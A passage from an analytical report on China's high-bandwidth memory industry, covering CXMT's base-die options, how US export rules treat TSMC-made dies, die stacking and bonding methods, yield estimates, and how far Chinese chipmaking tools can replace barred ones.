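JEDEC's standard may also require a lower speed than the samples deliver. The official speed for HBM4E will be around 12 gigabits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* (2026). A base die could therefore meet the standard and still be a quarter slower than the best ones.

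### CXMT's options

The speeds in this table are estimates of what each base die could support, based on foreign makers' results with similar processes. CXMT's memory dies would probably limit the finished stack to about 10 gigabits a second per pin even with a faster base die.

| Base die | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Power use | Effect on China's supply of AI processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's own G5 memory process | 8–10 | Highest | None |
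| 14 or 12 nm logic from SMIC | 10 or more | Moderate | Small |
| 7 nm logic from SMIC | 10 or more | Lower | Large |
| 5 or 3 nm logic from TSMC | 16 or more | Lowest | None, but US rules stand in the way |

#### Making the die itself

CXMT could follow Micron and make the base die on its own DRAM process. It would not need a foundry, and an 8-high stack would take nine dies from its production lines instead of eight.

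Micron's memory-process base dies have supported speeds of 9 to just over 11 gigabits a second. CXMT's newest phone memory is about 11% slower than its rivals', and a similar gap in base dies would give CXMT 8 to 10 gigabits a second. That would meet the HBM4 standard, but CXMT's HBM3E has so far lagged further, performing more like HBM3, whose standard speed is a third lower.

Heat would be the main drawback. At 1.1 volts, the same circuits would use about 1.9 times as much switching energy as at 0.8 volts. CXMT is already struggling with heat in its stacks, so it might have to run the memory more slowly or stack eight dies instead of twelve.

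#### A 14- or 12-nanometre die from SMIC

SMIC already makes 7-nanometre processors for Huawei without EUV, so it can readily make 14- and 12-nanometre chips. TSMC doesn't use EUV for its 12-nanometre chips either.

SMIC's version is less certain to run as fast as TSMC's. Processes with similar names can differ in speed and power use, and a PHY running at 10 gigabits a second or more is hard to design. Foreign chipmakers can buy finished PHY designs rated at 16 gigabits a second from companies such as Cadence, Rambus and Synopsys. A Chinese team would probably have to develop its own for SMIC's process, and then make sure SMIC's base dies fit CXMT's memory dies precisely. This could take several attempts, but it doesn't require a machine that China cannot buy.

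Making the base dies would take fairly few logic wafers. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use about 55,000 DRAM wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027. If base dies are the same size as memory dies, 35% of memory dies and 80% of base dies work, and CXMT builds 8-high stacks, it would need about 3,000 logic wafers a month (55,000 × 0.35 ÷ 8 ÷ 0.8). If 80% of memory dies worked, it would need nearly 7,000.

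SMIC can use many of the same machines for 14-nanometre base dies as for Huawei's 7-nanometre processors. If it is short of immersion lithography or etching capacity, making the base dies could therefore mean making fewer AI processors, even though the wafers would not come directly out of the 7-nanometre supply.

#### A 7-nanometre die from SMIC

A 7-nanometre base die would use less power and leave more room for extra functions, but SMIC would have to make it on the same process that China needs for its AI processors. An HBM4 base die covers about 141 square millimetres, so an AI chip with four stacks would need about 564 square millimetres of base dies, roughly two-thirds the area of the largest processor die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Base dies could come close to doubling the amount of 7-nanometre silicon in each AI chip.

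SMIC does not publish yields for its advanced processes. Zakaria wrote in late 2025 that, without EUV, SMIC was struggling to move beyond 7 nanometres without very low yields. Base dies are smaller than large processors, so the same density of defects would spoil a smaller share of them. If defects fell at random and 30% of 600-square-millimetre processors worked, about 75% of base dies would work.

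SMIC could therefore make 7-nanometre base dies, but CXMT would seldom have good reason to order them. TSMC's results suggest that a 12-nanometre base die is already faster than CXMT's memory dies require, so most of the benefit of moving to 7 nanometres would be lower power consumption. China would probably gain more from using the same wafers for processors.

### Would an order at TSMC escape export controls?

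Zakaria wrote that base dies ordered from TSMC would probably fall outside the export controls. Based on the text of the US rules, he appears to have been right about what a base die is but wrong about how the rules would treat it.

US export rules apply to TSMC because it makes its chips with American tools and software. The main entry for AI chips, 3A090.a, covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more if the chip has enough performance for its area. The score depends on how many multiplications a chip can do each second and how many bits each one involves. A base die that only passes data along does almost no multiplication, so it would score close to zero.

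But in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added Note 1, which covers any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that are not flat. TSMC's 12-nanometre process meets both conditions. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a, and the foundry cannot rely on the customer's word alone that it isn't. The bureau introduced the rule after seeing Chinese companies use intermediaries and shell companies to get round the controls.

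There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. **A trusted designer vouches for the chip.** The bureau has a list of approved designers, which includes Micron and Nvidia, and it also allows for "authorised" designers from Taiwan and certain other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot qualify, so CXMT and Huawei could not get round this by using a foreign subsidiary.
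2. **The foundry packages the chip itself outside China.** It must then confirm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for packages without HBM.
3. **An approved packaging company does the packaging.** It has to give the same confirmation. The bureau's original list named 24 companies, all with headquarters outside China.

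The 30-billion-transistor limit would not be a problem. To reach it, a 141-square-millimetre base die would need more than 210 million transistors per square millimetre, a higher density than TSMC's 5-nanometre process achieves.

The packaging requirement is much harder to meet. CXMT needs bare base dies so that it can stack its memory on them in China. If TSMC shipped them bare, no trusted company would have packaged them, so the presumption would stand and TSMC would need a US licence.

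CXMT could instead send its memory dies to an approved packaging company in Taiwan. The finished stack would count as HBM under a separate entry, 3A090.c, which explicitly includes memory attached to a logic die with a PHY. Sending the stack to China would require a licence that the bureau refuses by default.

The third route does not specify where the packaging must take place, so an approved company's factory in China might qualify. But the HBM entry also covers transfers within China, so that company could still need a licence to hand over the finished stacks.

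The same rule applies to Samsung's foundry, which would have little reason to help a competitor anyway. A foreign foundry could supply base dies made with older, flat transistors at 20 nanometres or above without triggering the presumption, but Chinese foundries can already make those. The bureau also tightened a rule for contract chipmakers in November 2026, which is unlikely to have helped Chinese designers. CXMT should therefore not count on TSMC unless Washington grants a licence or a middleman deceives the foundry.

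### Could a custom interface make up the difference?

Wang and colleagues argue that Huawei and CXMT can close their bandwidth gap by ignoring JEDEC's standards, which allow stacks from different makers to work with the same processor. Huawei designs its own AI processors and says it designs its own HBM, so it can choose any connection between them that CXMT or another manufacturer can build.

#### How it would work

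The most direct approach is to use more pins. A stack with 4,096 data pins, each running at only 6.4 gigabits a second, would carry 3,277 gigabytes a second, more than the roughly 3,000 that Samsung's HBM4 carries. Adding pins generally uses less power than making each one faster. But each extra pin needs its own circuits, bumps and wiring, and the stack may need more vias too. Tom's Hardware suggests that a 3,072-pin interface might be a reasonable compromise for HBM5.

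A wider interface is useful only if the memory dies can supply enough data to use it. Each HBM die is divided into many banks, sections that work in parallel. Micron's HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die. According to Tom's Hardware, a single HBM3E die can supply 256 gigabytes a second, so eight together could in principle supply 2,048, as much as standard HBM4. A normal 8-high HBM3E stack delivers only 1,229 gigabytes a second, partly because its dies share connections.

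A custom design could give each die its own connections and use more of this bandwidth. CXMT could then get closer to HBM4's bandwidth without a finer DRAM process. But the design would need more vias, which are already a major source of CXMT's failures, and it would produce more heat because all the dies would be working at the same time.

Samsung has described other changes that would suit China. It proposes replacing the standard PHY with a simpler link between the base die and the processor. This would shrink the block on the base die from more than 32 square millimetres to about 13, and would also shrink the matching block on the processor. Samsung would also move the memory controller, which manages requests for data, from the processor to the base die. It estimates that controllers take up 5% to 10% of an AI processor, and that using the space for computing could raise performance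 by 10% to 20%.

That could be especially valuable to Huawei. If SMIC made the base die at 14 or 12 nanometres, Huawei could move the controller onto it and free up scarce 7-nanometre silicon. But the controller would be larger and use more power on the older process, and Samsung warns that packing the interface into a smaller area creates hot spots.

Foreign companies are making the same changes with better processes. Nvidia's version, NVHBM, reportedly requires a 3-nanometre base die from TSMC and 1c or 1γ memory dies, according to Hardwareluxx's *Für NVHBM*. Custom HBM could therefore help China catch up with today's standard HBM4, but is unlikely to close the gap with the custom memory Nvidia will use.

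#### What is known about Huawei's HBM

Huawei has said little to show whether it is doing any of this. The Atlas 350 card it launched in March uses an Ascend 950PR processor, according to Tom's Hardware, but the card's HBM capacity of 112 gigabytes does not show how many pins each stack has, which process the base die uses or who made the memory dies. Huawei could have designed the base die and interface and still be using foreign DRAM.

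#### What it cannot fix

A wider interface does not make memory dies denser, so it does not reduce CXMT's disadvantage in capacity. It also ties the memory to one processor. T-Head and Cambricon, which are testing CXMT's HBM3E, would have to redesign their chips to use Huawei's version. Huawei could no longer switch to smuggled foreign HBM when CXMT's supply ran short, unless its processors supported both interfaces.

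A custom interface would also do little for yield. Samsung's design can replace some faulty memory cells with spare memory on the base die, which could save a few dies from being discarded. But spare memory cannot repair a cracked die or a failed joint between two dies.

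## Can Chinese makers stack 12 or 16 dies?

CXMT can probably learn to stack 12 dies, and the equipment it lacks doesn't make 16 impossible. But it may need years before most stacks this tall work. It has struggled to make even 8-die stacks reliably, and each extra layer adds another chance of failure.

With 24-gigabit dies, an 8-high stack holds 24 gigabytes, a 12-high stack holds 36 and a 16-high stack holds 48. CXMT planned to go from 4-high HBM2 to 8-high HBM3 and then to 12-high HBM3E in 2027, according to 조's *중국 CXMT 맹추격, 올해 HBM3·내년 HBM3E 양산 목표*.

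### Making the vias

A maker usually forms the through-silicon vias while the wafer is still at its full thickness. It etches thousands of narrow holes partway into the silicon, lines them with an insulator and a barrier against copper, and fills them with copper by electroplating. The copper has to fill each hole from the bottom up, because if it closes over the top first, it traps a void that weakens or breaks the connection. Copper also expands about six times as much as silicon when it warms, so later heating can push it out of the hole or crack the silicon around it.

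A die has so many vias that even rare faults matter. If each via has a 99.99% chance of working and a die needs all of its 3,000 vias, about 74% of dies survive this step (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). With 8,000 vias, about 45% do. Makers therefore add spare vias and route signals around broken ones.

Foreign makers found this step hard too. In 2024, through-silicon via yields for HBM3E were around 40% to 60% across the industry, while SK Hynix's HBM3E yield was approaching 80%, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"*.

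### How many vias does CXMT use?

The usual figure for CXMT is about 3,000 vias, but the evidence for it is poor. It comes from Chosun's September report, and summaries of the report differ on what it describes. *80% брака* gives it as the number in one of CXMT's HBM chips, while DonanımHaber gives it as typical of any HBM chip. The US definition of advanced DRAM also uses a limit of 3,000 vias per die, so the figure may have come from the rule rather than a measurement.

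Megaobzor's *CXMT запускает производство памяти HBM в форм-факторе HBM3E* applies the figure to each die in CXMT's HBM3E. It compares this with about 5,000 per die in Samsung's HBM2 and more than 8,000 in SK Hynix's HBM3, but gives no source for those numbers. The best-sourced foreign figure is SK Hynix's own of more than 20,000 for HBM4.

If CXMT really uses only 3,000 vias per die, its HBM3E would struggle to reach full speed. Vias carry power and commands as well as data. If a third of them carry data, each data via would need to run at about 9.8 gigabits a second for the stack to deliver HBM3E's 1,229 gigabytes a second, compared with 3.7 gigabits a second if each die had 8,000 vias. With fewer power vias, the voltage would also drop in the upper dies when much of the memory is working at once. Either problem could help explain why CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3 in tests.

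HBM4 would be even harder. It has 2,048 data pins, so a die with 3,000 vias would have fewer than 1,000 left for everything else if each pin used one via. CXMT would almost certainly need many more vias per die, and it already has trouble making them.

### Thinning the wafer

The vias end partway through the wafer, so the maker has to remove most of the silicon from the back to reach them. It glues the wafer face down to a stiff carrier, grinds down the back and etches away the last few micrometres to expose the copper. It then adds tiny solder bumps, detaches the carrier and cuts the wafer into dies.

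The dies must be thin enough for the whole stack to fit within a height limit. That limit was 720 micrometres up to HBM3E and is 775 micrometres for HBM4, according to a talk by SK Hynix's Jaesik Lee that Tom's Hardware reported in August. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* notes that JEDEC's public release on HBM4 gives no height. The table divides each limit by the number of dies, including the base die, to show the average height available for a die and the gap next to it.

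| Stack | Room per layer at 720 µm | Room per layer at 775 µm |
|---|---|---|
| 8-high | 80 µm | 86 µm |
| 12-high | 55 µm | 60 µm |
| 16-high | 42 µm | 46 µm |
| 20-high | 34 µm | 37 µm |

Lee said SK Hynix thins the dies in its 16-high HBM4 to around 50 micrometres. Sixteen dies of exactly 50 micrometres would be too tall on their own, so they must be somewhat thinner.

Thin dies bend easily. Stiffness is proportional to the cube of thickness, so a die four-fifths as thick is about half as stiff. The metal and insulating layers on its front shrink by a different amount than the silicon as they cool, which makes the die curl. Small nicks that the grinder or saw leaves along the edges can grow into cracks when a later machine presses or heats the die.

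Thinning the dies also makes it harder to remove heat. Grinding the back of a die removes silicon, which conducts heat well, but leaves the oxide layers, which conduct it poorly. A 16-high stack therefore contains proportionally more oxide. SK Hynix estimates that the thermal burden has grown 2.2 times over the generations it compared, partly because faster pins concentrate more power in the same area.

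### Two ways to bond the dies

In thermocompression bonding with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), the maker puts a sheet of film between each pair of dies and presses down with a hot tool. The film softens, the solder bumps join, and the film then holds the dies together and fills the gap. Samsung and Micron use this method.

SK Hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It first tacks each die in place with heat, then heats the completed stack to melt all the solder and join the dies at once. It then fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound, a mixture of epoxy and fine silica, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 CXMT, 韓 HBM3 추격 나서...내년 'MR-MUF' 방식 양산* (2025).

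| | TC-NCF | MR-MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the dies | Heat and pressure on one die at a time | One heating for the whole stack |
| Filling the gaps | Film, during bonding | Liquid compound, after bonding |
| Speed | Slower | Faster |
| Heat removal | Worse | Better |
| Control of warping | Better | Worse |
| Typical faults | Cracks from pressure, film trapped between bumps | Joints that warping pulls open, voids in the compound |
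| Foreign users | Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix |

MR-MUF puts less heat stress on the stack because the main heating happens once. With TC-NCF, the maker reheats the lowest joints of a 12-high stack each time it adds another die. Heat removal also affects reliability after the sale, and Zakaria calls HBM failures the leading cause of AI chip failures.

The drawback is that nothing presses the dies flat while the solder melts. A curled die can lift some bumps away from their pads or squash others together, and the maker can't correct each layer separately. SK Hynix added a temporary bonding step to deal with this, and calls the resulting process advanced MR-MUF. Zakaria suggests that CXMT may copy it.

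In 16-high HBM4, SK Hynix leaves half as much space between dies as in 12-high. The shorter bumps can absorb less warping, and the liquid compound has to fill a narrower gap without trapping air. Lee described filling these gaps while controlling warping as the main manufacturing challenge of 16-high stacks.

SK Hynix has shown that MR-MUF works at 12-high. *なぜ巨大チップは歪んで壊れるのか?* (大原, 2026) reports that its engineers scanned finished HBM4 stacks with ultrasound and found no voids at the joints. Electrical resistance through the stack also hardly changed after humidity and temperature tests. But as 大原 points out, the engineers say only that they thoroughly optimised the process and materials using test samples. CXMT would have to work out the details itself.

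### The moulding compound

The compound may be harder for CXMT to get than the bonding machine. It has to flow easily into gaps a few micrometres high, harden without shrinking much, expand at a similar rate to the dies and carry heat away. More silica improves heat flow and reduces expansion but makes the liquid thicker, and large silica particles can block a narrow gap.

SK Hynix buys its compound from the Japanese company NAMICS under an exclusive deal, according to Zakaria. The two companies developed it together over several years to suit SK Hynix's process. Export controls therefore have little to do with this shortage, and lifting them would not give CXMT the material.

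Some Chinese sources name a domestic company, Huahai Chengke, as CXMT's supplier, but Zakaria could not confirm this. Even with a willing supplier, he expects CXMT and the supplier to need years of joint work to reach a high yield. Any change to the die thickness, bump height or number of layers can require a new version of the compound.

### Which method does CXMT use?

CXMT probably uses MR-MUF for HBM3. An industry source told ZDNet Korea in November 2025 that CXMT had developed both methods but chosen MR-MUF for HBM3. Jeongdong Choe of TechInsights said CXMT had been discussing MR-MUF internally since 2024. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* again reported that CXMT had adopted it.

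Wang and colleagues still called the choice "debatable" in June, and CXMT has not confirmed it. No one has reported which method CXMT uses for HBM3E, or whether the updated version uses different bonding.

If CXMT uses MR-MUF, it has chosen the method with the better record in stacks of 12 or more dies. But MR-MUF depends more on controlling warping and on a compound that CXMT cannot buy from the market leader's supplier. TC-NCF would have been easier to start with and might have given better yields on CXMT's first 8-high stacks.

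Either method needs a bonder to position and heat each die. US rules leave bonders largely unrestricted, but Hanmi of South Korea, which has more than 70% of the market, reportedly stopped exporting them to China in 2025 under American pressure, according to *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History*. CXMT can turn to other foreign suppliers, but it would have to repeat some of its process development if it changed machines.

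### How failures multiply with height

A stack normally works only if every layer works. If each layer has the same chance of success and failures are independent, then:

stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

Wang and colleagues assume that 70% of CXMT's 8-high HBM3 stacks survive assembly and testing. That implies a success rate of 0.7^(1/8), or about 95.6%, for each layer. At that rate, 59% of 12-high stacks and 49% of 16-high stacks would survive. To keep the yield at 70%, CXMT would have to cut failures per layer from 4.4% to 2.9% for 12-high stacks and to 2.2% for 16-high stacks.

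The result depends heavily on where CXMT is losing its output now. Chosun's sources put the overall yield at about 20% and blamed mainly the vias and the joining of dies. If that 20% refers only to stacks built from good dies, CXMT is in a much worse position:

| 8-high stacks that survive | Success per layer | 12-high stacks that survive | 16-high stacks that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.8% | 9% | 4% |
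| 70% | 95.6% | 59% | 49% |
| 90% | 98.7% | 85% | 81% |

At 70%, CXMT could sensibly start making 12-high stacks now and improve as it went. At 20%, more than nine in ten 12-high stacks would fail, and each failure would waste up to twelve good memory dies. The 70% figure is an analyst's assumption, so it is weak evidence that the true figure is that high. ZDNet Korea estimated in late 2025 that about 70% of CXMT's ordinary memory dies on the same G4 process worked, and attributed the much lower HBM yield to the extra processing that HBM needs. That processing includes both the vias and the stacking, so the estimate doesn't show which has the lower yield.

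#### Where the calculation goes wrong

Failures in a stack are not independent. Some faults, such as a bad base die or a moulding mistake, are as likely in a short stack as in a tall one. If all of CXMT's losses were like this, a 12-high stack would have the same yield as an 8-high one. Faults also cluster. One badly warped die can spoil the joints above and below it, and a poor batch of compound can ruin a whole day's stacks but not the next day's.

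Other effects make tall stacks worse than the formula predicts. A 12-high stack needs thinner dies and smaller gaps than an 8-high one, so every layer is harder to make, including the first eight. Small tilts and misalignments can add up towards the top. The lower dies also run hotter because their heat must pass through more layers, so some tall stacks will fail the final test even when every joint is sound.

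The second group of effects probably matters more for a company new to 12-high stacks, so 59% is probably optimistic for CXMT's first attempts, even if the 70% starting point is right. Wang and colleagues also expect a lower yield at 12-high but don't give a figure.

#### Testing can only limit the damage

Testing the dies before stacking can't catch every problem. A die may crack during bonding, or work well alone but fail when the dies around it heat up. Once the compound has hardened, the maker can't take the stack apart to replace a layer. It can use spare vias or spare memory cells to work around small faults, or sell a slow stack for less demanding work.

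The final test also determines which stacks count as good. CXMT could raise its reported yield by accepting slower stacks, which may partly explain why its HBM3E performs like HBM3. A rising yield would be better evidence of progress if speed did not fall.

### When hybrid bonding becomes necessary

Solder bumps take up height, and a stack with enough dies has no room for them. Hybrid bonding joins the dies without bumps. The maker polishes the two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with copper pads a few nanometres below the surrounding insulator. The two insulator layers stick together on contact. Heating the dies to between 200 and 300°C then makes the copper expand until the pads meet and fuse.

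The polished surface can vary by only about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). A particle less than a micrometre across can hold the surfaces apart over many pads. If polishing hollows out the copper too deeply, a fault called dishing, the pads don't touch. Solder tolerates much more unevenness because it flows to fill small differences in height.

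SK Hynix calculates that, compared with MR-MUF, hybrid bonding would allow dies up to 24% thicker in a 20-high stack and cut resistance to heat flow by about 35%, which would keep the stack cooler. Hybrid bonding could also place connections less than 18 micrometres apart, compared with 30 today.

#### How JEDEC postponed it

The industry once expected to need hybrid bonding for 16-high HBM4, and Samsung publicly committed to it in May 2025. The higher thickness limit of 775 micrometres removed the immediate need by giving a 16-high stack about 3 micrometres more per layer, enough for SK Hynix to keep using solder. TechNews' *JEDEC 放寬 HBM 厚度規範，傳三星、SK 海力士延後導入混合鍵合技術* (2026) reported in July that both Korean companies might leave hybrid bonding out of HBM4 for this reason.

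The new limit matches the thickness of a standard logic wafer. A taller stack would rise above the processor beside it and obstruct the metal plate that cools them both. The industry is nevertheless discussing a limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-high stacks. At 900, each layer would have about 43 micrometres, slightly more than each layer of a 16-high stack had under the old limit of 720.

SK Hynix does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E either, so HBM5 would be the earliest generation to use it. Counterpoint Research expects full-scale production around 2029 or 2030. Process control and cost could delay hybrid bonding further, past the start of HBM5, according to Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*.

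The delay helps CXMT. If hybrid bonding had become essential at HBM4, CXMT would have had to master it while still learning to use solder. Instead, it can aim for HBM4 and even HBM4E with the kind of bonding it already uses. Restricting hybrid bonding equipment would therefore do little to limit the HBM that CXMT can make this decade, unless CXMT chose to adopt the technique early. AI Frontiers argued in February that Washington should restrict this equipment because future generations of HBM will depend on hybrid bonding.

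### How far would China's experience with flash memory help?

China is unusually strong in wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding. YMTC makes flash memory by building the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonding the two face to face, a method it calls Xtacking. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025, which suggests that the technology is valuable outside China too.

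HBM needs a different version of the technique. YMTC aligns two whole wafers once, bonds them and then cuts them into individual stacks. This is fast and precise, but it inevitably bonds some good dies to defective ones. The losses are tolerable with two high-yield wafers. With twelve wafers, each with 90% good dies, only about 28% of the stacks would contain twelve good dies (0.9¹²).

HBM makers therefore prefer to test the dies first and bond only the good ones, one at a time. They must keep each die perfectly clean after cutting, which creates dust, handle silicon far thinner than a full wafer, and repeat the bond up to sixteen times. Lee said 16 or 20 layers are "very different from the one-layer stacking." YMTC's experience with polishing, cleaning and copper pads would carry over to HBM, but its experience with whole wafers would help less with handling separate dies.

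CXMT appears to be testing its own DRAM made from two bonded wafers in Hefei, according to World Journal's *傳長鑫存儲研發顛覆性新DRAM 可用DUV生產高密度記憶體*. This work would give its engineers similar practice with whole wafers.

Hybrid bonding could therefore be a Chinese strength in HBM5, when foreign makers will also be new to using it for HBM. It is unlikely to fix CXMT's yield problems before then.

### A hard limit or a matter of time?

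Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle for CXMT's HBM, while Zakaria expects it only to slow the company down. The individual steps mostly fit Zakaria's view. Foreign makers solved warping, voids and poor joints by adjusting their processes over many production runs, using equipment that CXMT can mostly buy or replace.

But learning could take years. SK Hynix took about four years to get from its first MR-MUF product, HBM2E, which entered volume production in 2020, to widespread production of 12-high stacks with HBM3E in 2024. Customers are still qualifying its 16-high HBM4. SK Hynix also had better equipment than CXMT and worked more closely with its materials supplier. If CXMT began serious work on MR-MUF in 2024 or 2025 and learned at the same pace, it would reach widespread 12-high production in 2028 or 2029. It could be faster because it knows which method works and can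 hire people who have used it. Its target of 2027 looks achievable for limited production but not for a good yield.

CXMT is investing in the facilities it needs to learn how to stack dies. It is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), due by the end of 2026. Two packaging and testing companies already operate next to its factory in Hefei, and one of them gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. This should help CXMT change its process sooner after a fault is found. CXMT has also worked on HBM samples with Tongfu, a large Chinese packaging company, although Tongfu's filings mention only ordinary DRAM and flash packaging.

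CXMT also needs tall stacks less than its roadmap suggests. An 8-high HBM4 stack can deliver full bandwidth, and SK Hynix told investors in October that shorter stacks let it make more units from the same capacity. Wang and colleagues note that Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra is likely to use 12-high HBM4E instead of 16-high, partly because the taller version wastes more wafers. But a Chinese AI chip with eight 8-high stacks would have 192 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 for eight 12-high stacks, so operators would need more chips to hold a large model.

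Stacking is therefore more likely to limit how much HBM China can make, and how much memory each stack holds, than which generation it can reach. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose by more than 20 percentage points in its first six months of mass production, so if CXMT's yield for 8-high stacks is still below 30% after a year of regular production, inexperience alone will no longer explain it. Poor via etching or an inadequate moulding compound will then look more likely.

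## How much of the barred equipment can Chinese toolmakers replace?

Chinese companies make machines for most of the steps in HBM production, and their etching and deposition machines can probably replace much of what American suppliers no longer sell to CXMT. Their lithography machines are much further behind. Chinese immersion machines have only just reached factories for testing, and a Chinese EUV machine that can print chips in volume is probably at least ten years away.

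### How much local toolmakers sell

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of spending on chipmaking tools in China rose from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% by 2026, according to an Economist article that the Hindustan Times carried in December. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports that Bernstein expects the share to rise from 28% this year to 52% in 2028.

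Bernstein's forecast looks optimistic. Goldman Sachs expects spending on these tools in China to grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). On those figures, local suppliers would have to raise their sales from about $12 billion to $32 billion, or by 60% a year, to meet Bernstein's forecast. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers grew by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026.

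Many reports give a higher local share for 2025, 35%, up from about 25% a year earlier. That figure is the share of tools installed in Chinese factories, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Local suppliers had only about 23% of sales by value, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. The machines Chinese chipmakers buy from local suppliers are evidently cheaper, on average, than those they buy abroad.

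The share also varies by type of tool. In 2025 it passed 40% for etching and deposition but was 25% for measurement and 18% for lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Most of the lithography machines were for older chips or packaging. The shares are much lower for advanced chips. Zakaria estimated in late 2025 that China could meet about 15% of its needs in advanced etching and 5% to 10% in deposition.

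Government policy accounts for some of the growth. Chipmakers must buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines locally, and the industry ministry offers subsidies of up to 15% on those purchases, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*. Chipmakers may therefore buy Chinese machines they would not otherwise have chosen.

The Chinese flash memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022, and it is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools. According to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026), it aims for 70% Chinese tools but still depends on foreign machines for its most advanced flash memory. CXMT would find 70% harder to reach because it makes DRAM, which needs finer lithography than flash.

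### Why specifications can mislead

Toolmakers' specifications usually describe a machine's best performance, but a chipmaker needs that performance on thousands of wafers a month. The specifications often leave out speed, reliability and uniformity across the wafer, which largely determine yield and cost.

Labels such as "28-nanometre" or "5-nanometre" add to the confusion. They name generations of logic chips, and a machine can be given the label for performing just one step in making them. Claims about local content can also mislead, because a machine with 90% Chinese parts still depends on imports if the other 10% includes its lenses or laser.

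The best evidence that a Chinese machine can replace a barred one is a customer using it in regular production and ordering more. Chinese chipmakers rarely disclose this, so the table has large gaps.

| Step | Chinese machines | Published specification | Reported use in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching capacitors and contacts | AMEC Primo nanova, Naura Accura NZ and LX | Primo nanova: 1x node and beyond | Not confirmed at CXMT |
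| Etching through-silicon vias | AMEC TSV300E, Naura PSE V300 | TSV300E: holes down to 1 µm wide and several hundred µm deep | Not confirmed at CXMT |
| Deposition | Piotech and Naura machines | Varies by film | YMTC and SMIC |
| Bonding | Maxwell hybrid bonder, U-Precision packaging tools | Not disclosed | Not confirmed |
| Inspection, measurement and testing | SiCarrier machines | Not disclosed | Not confirmed |
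| Immersion lithography | Aishengna scanner | 28 nm class, with no speed or overlay figures | Factory tests only |
| EUV lithography | Shenzhen prototype | Not disclosed | None |

### Etching

AMEC and Naura are China's leading makers of etching machines. Naura has about 30% of the Chinese etching market, according to Tom's Hardware. Both companies make machines that etch the deep capacitor holes in DRAM and the contacts beneath them. Zakaria doubts that AMEC's Primo nanova can handle the newest nodes but thinks Naura's machines may be good enough.

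The main test of an etching machine is how deep a hole it can etch relative to the hole's width. Capacitors were about 40 times as deep as they were wide at the 1x node, and estimates for advanced nodes are closer to 60. CXMT's G5 needs a ratio of 45, so a machine that truly works at 1x is close to good enough. CXMT's planned 4F² cell could need a ratio of about 68, which would be much harder for Chinese etchers to reach.

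CXMT also has American etchers from before 2025 and can buy Japanese ones, so G5's success does not show that Chinese machines can do this work. AMEC has reportedly sent a 5-nanometre etcher to TSMC for testing on advanced lines, but logic chips need much shallower holes than DRAM capacitors do.

Chinese etchers look better suited to through-silicon vias. HBM vias are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, well within the range AMEC advertises for its TSV300E. Naura publishes no figures for its PSE V300, though Zakaria assumes it performs about as well.

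AMEC's width and depth figures do not show how fast or evenly the machine etches. On a small HBM line, uneven depth would matter more than low speed, because when CXMT ground down the back of the wafer, shallow vias would stay buried and deep ones would stick out.

Chosun's sources name through-silicon vias as a main cause of HBM failures. The fault may lie in filling the holes with copper rather than etching them, so the failures do not prove that Chinese etchers are inadequate. Zakaria had earlier thought vias were not a problem for CXMT because its output rivalled that of leading memory makers, but nearly all of that output was ordinary DRAM, which usually has no through-silicon vias.

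### Deposition

Among Chinese tools, deposition machines have the clearest record of use in production. Piotech's share of one type of deposition equipment on YMTC's flash memory lines has risen from 15% to 30%, according to VietNamNet. Naura's furnaces, which grow oxide films and spread dopants through silicon, reportedly have a share of more than 60% on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

The Piotech machines use plasma to lay down films quickly on fairly open surfaces. DRAM also needs a slower method, atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. This method can coat the inside of a deep capacitor hole evenly and make the thin walls used in multi-patterning. Piotech's success at YMTC is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese machines can make the most demanding DRAM films.

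Naura also offers machines for lining vias and cleaning HBM wafers. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear whether CXMT or anyone else had fully qualified them for mass production. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell CXMT deposition machines, which eases the pressure from the American restrictions.

### Bonding

Maxwell has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for HBM, but CXMT can probably keep using solder until HBM5. U-Precision sells HBM packaging equipment, but has not made clear exactly what the equipment is or whether any customer uses it commercially.

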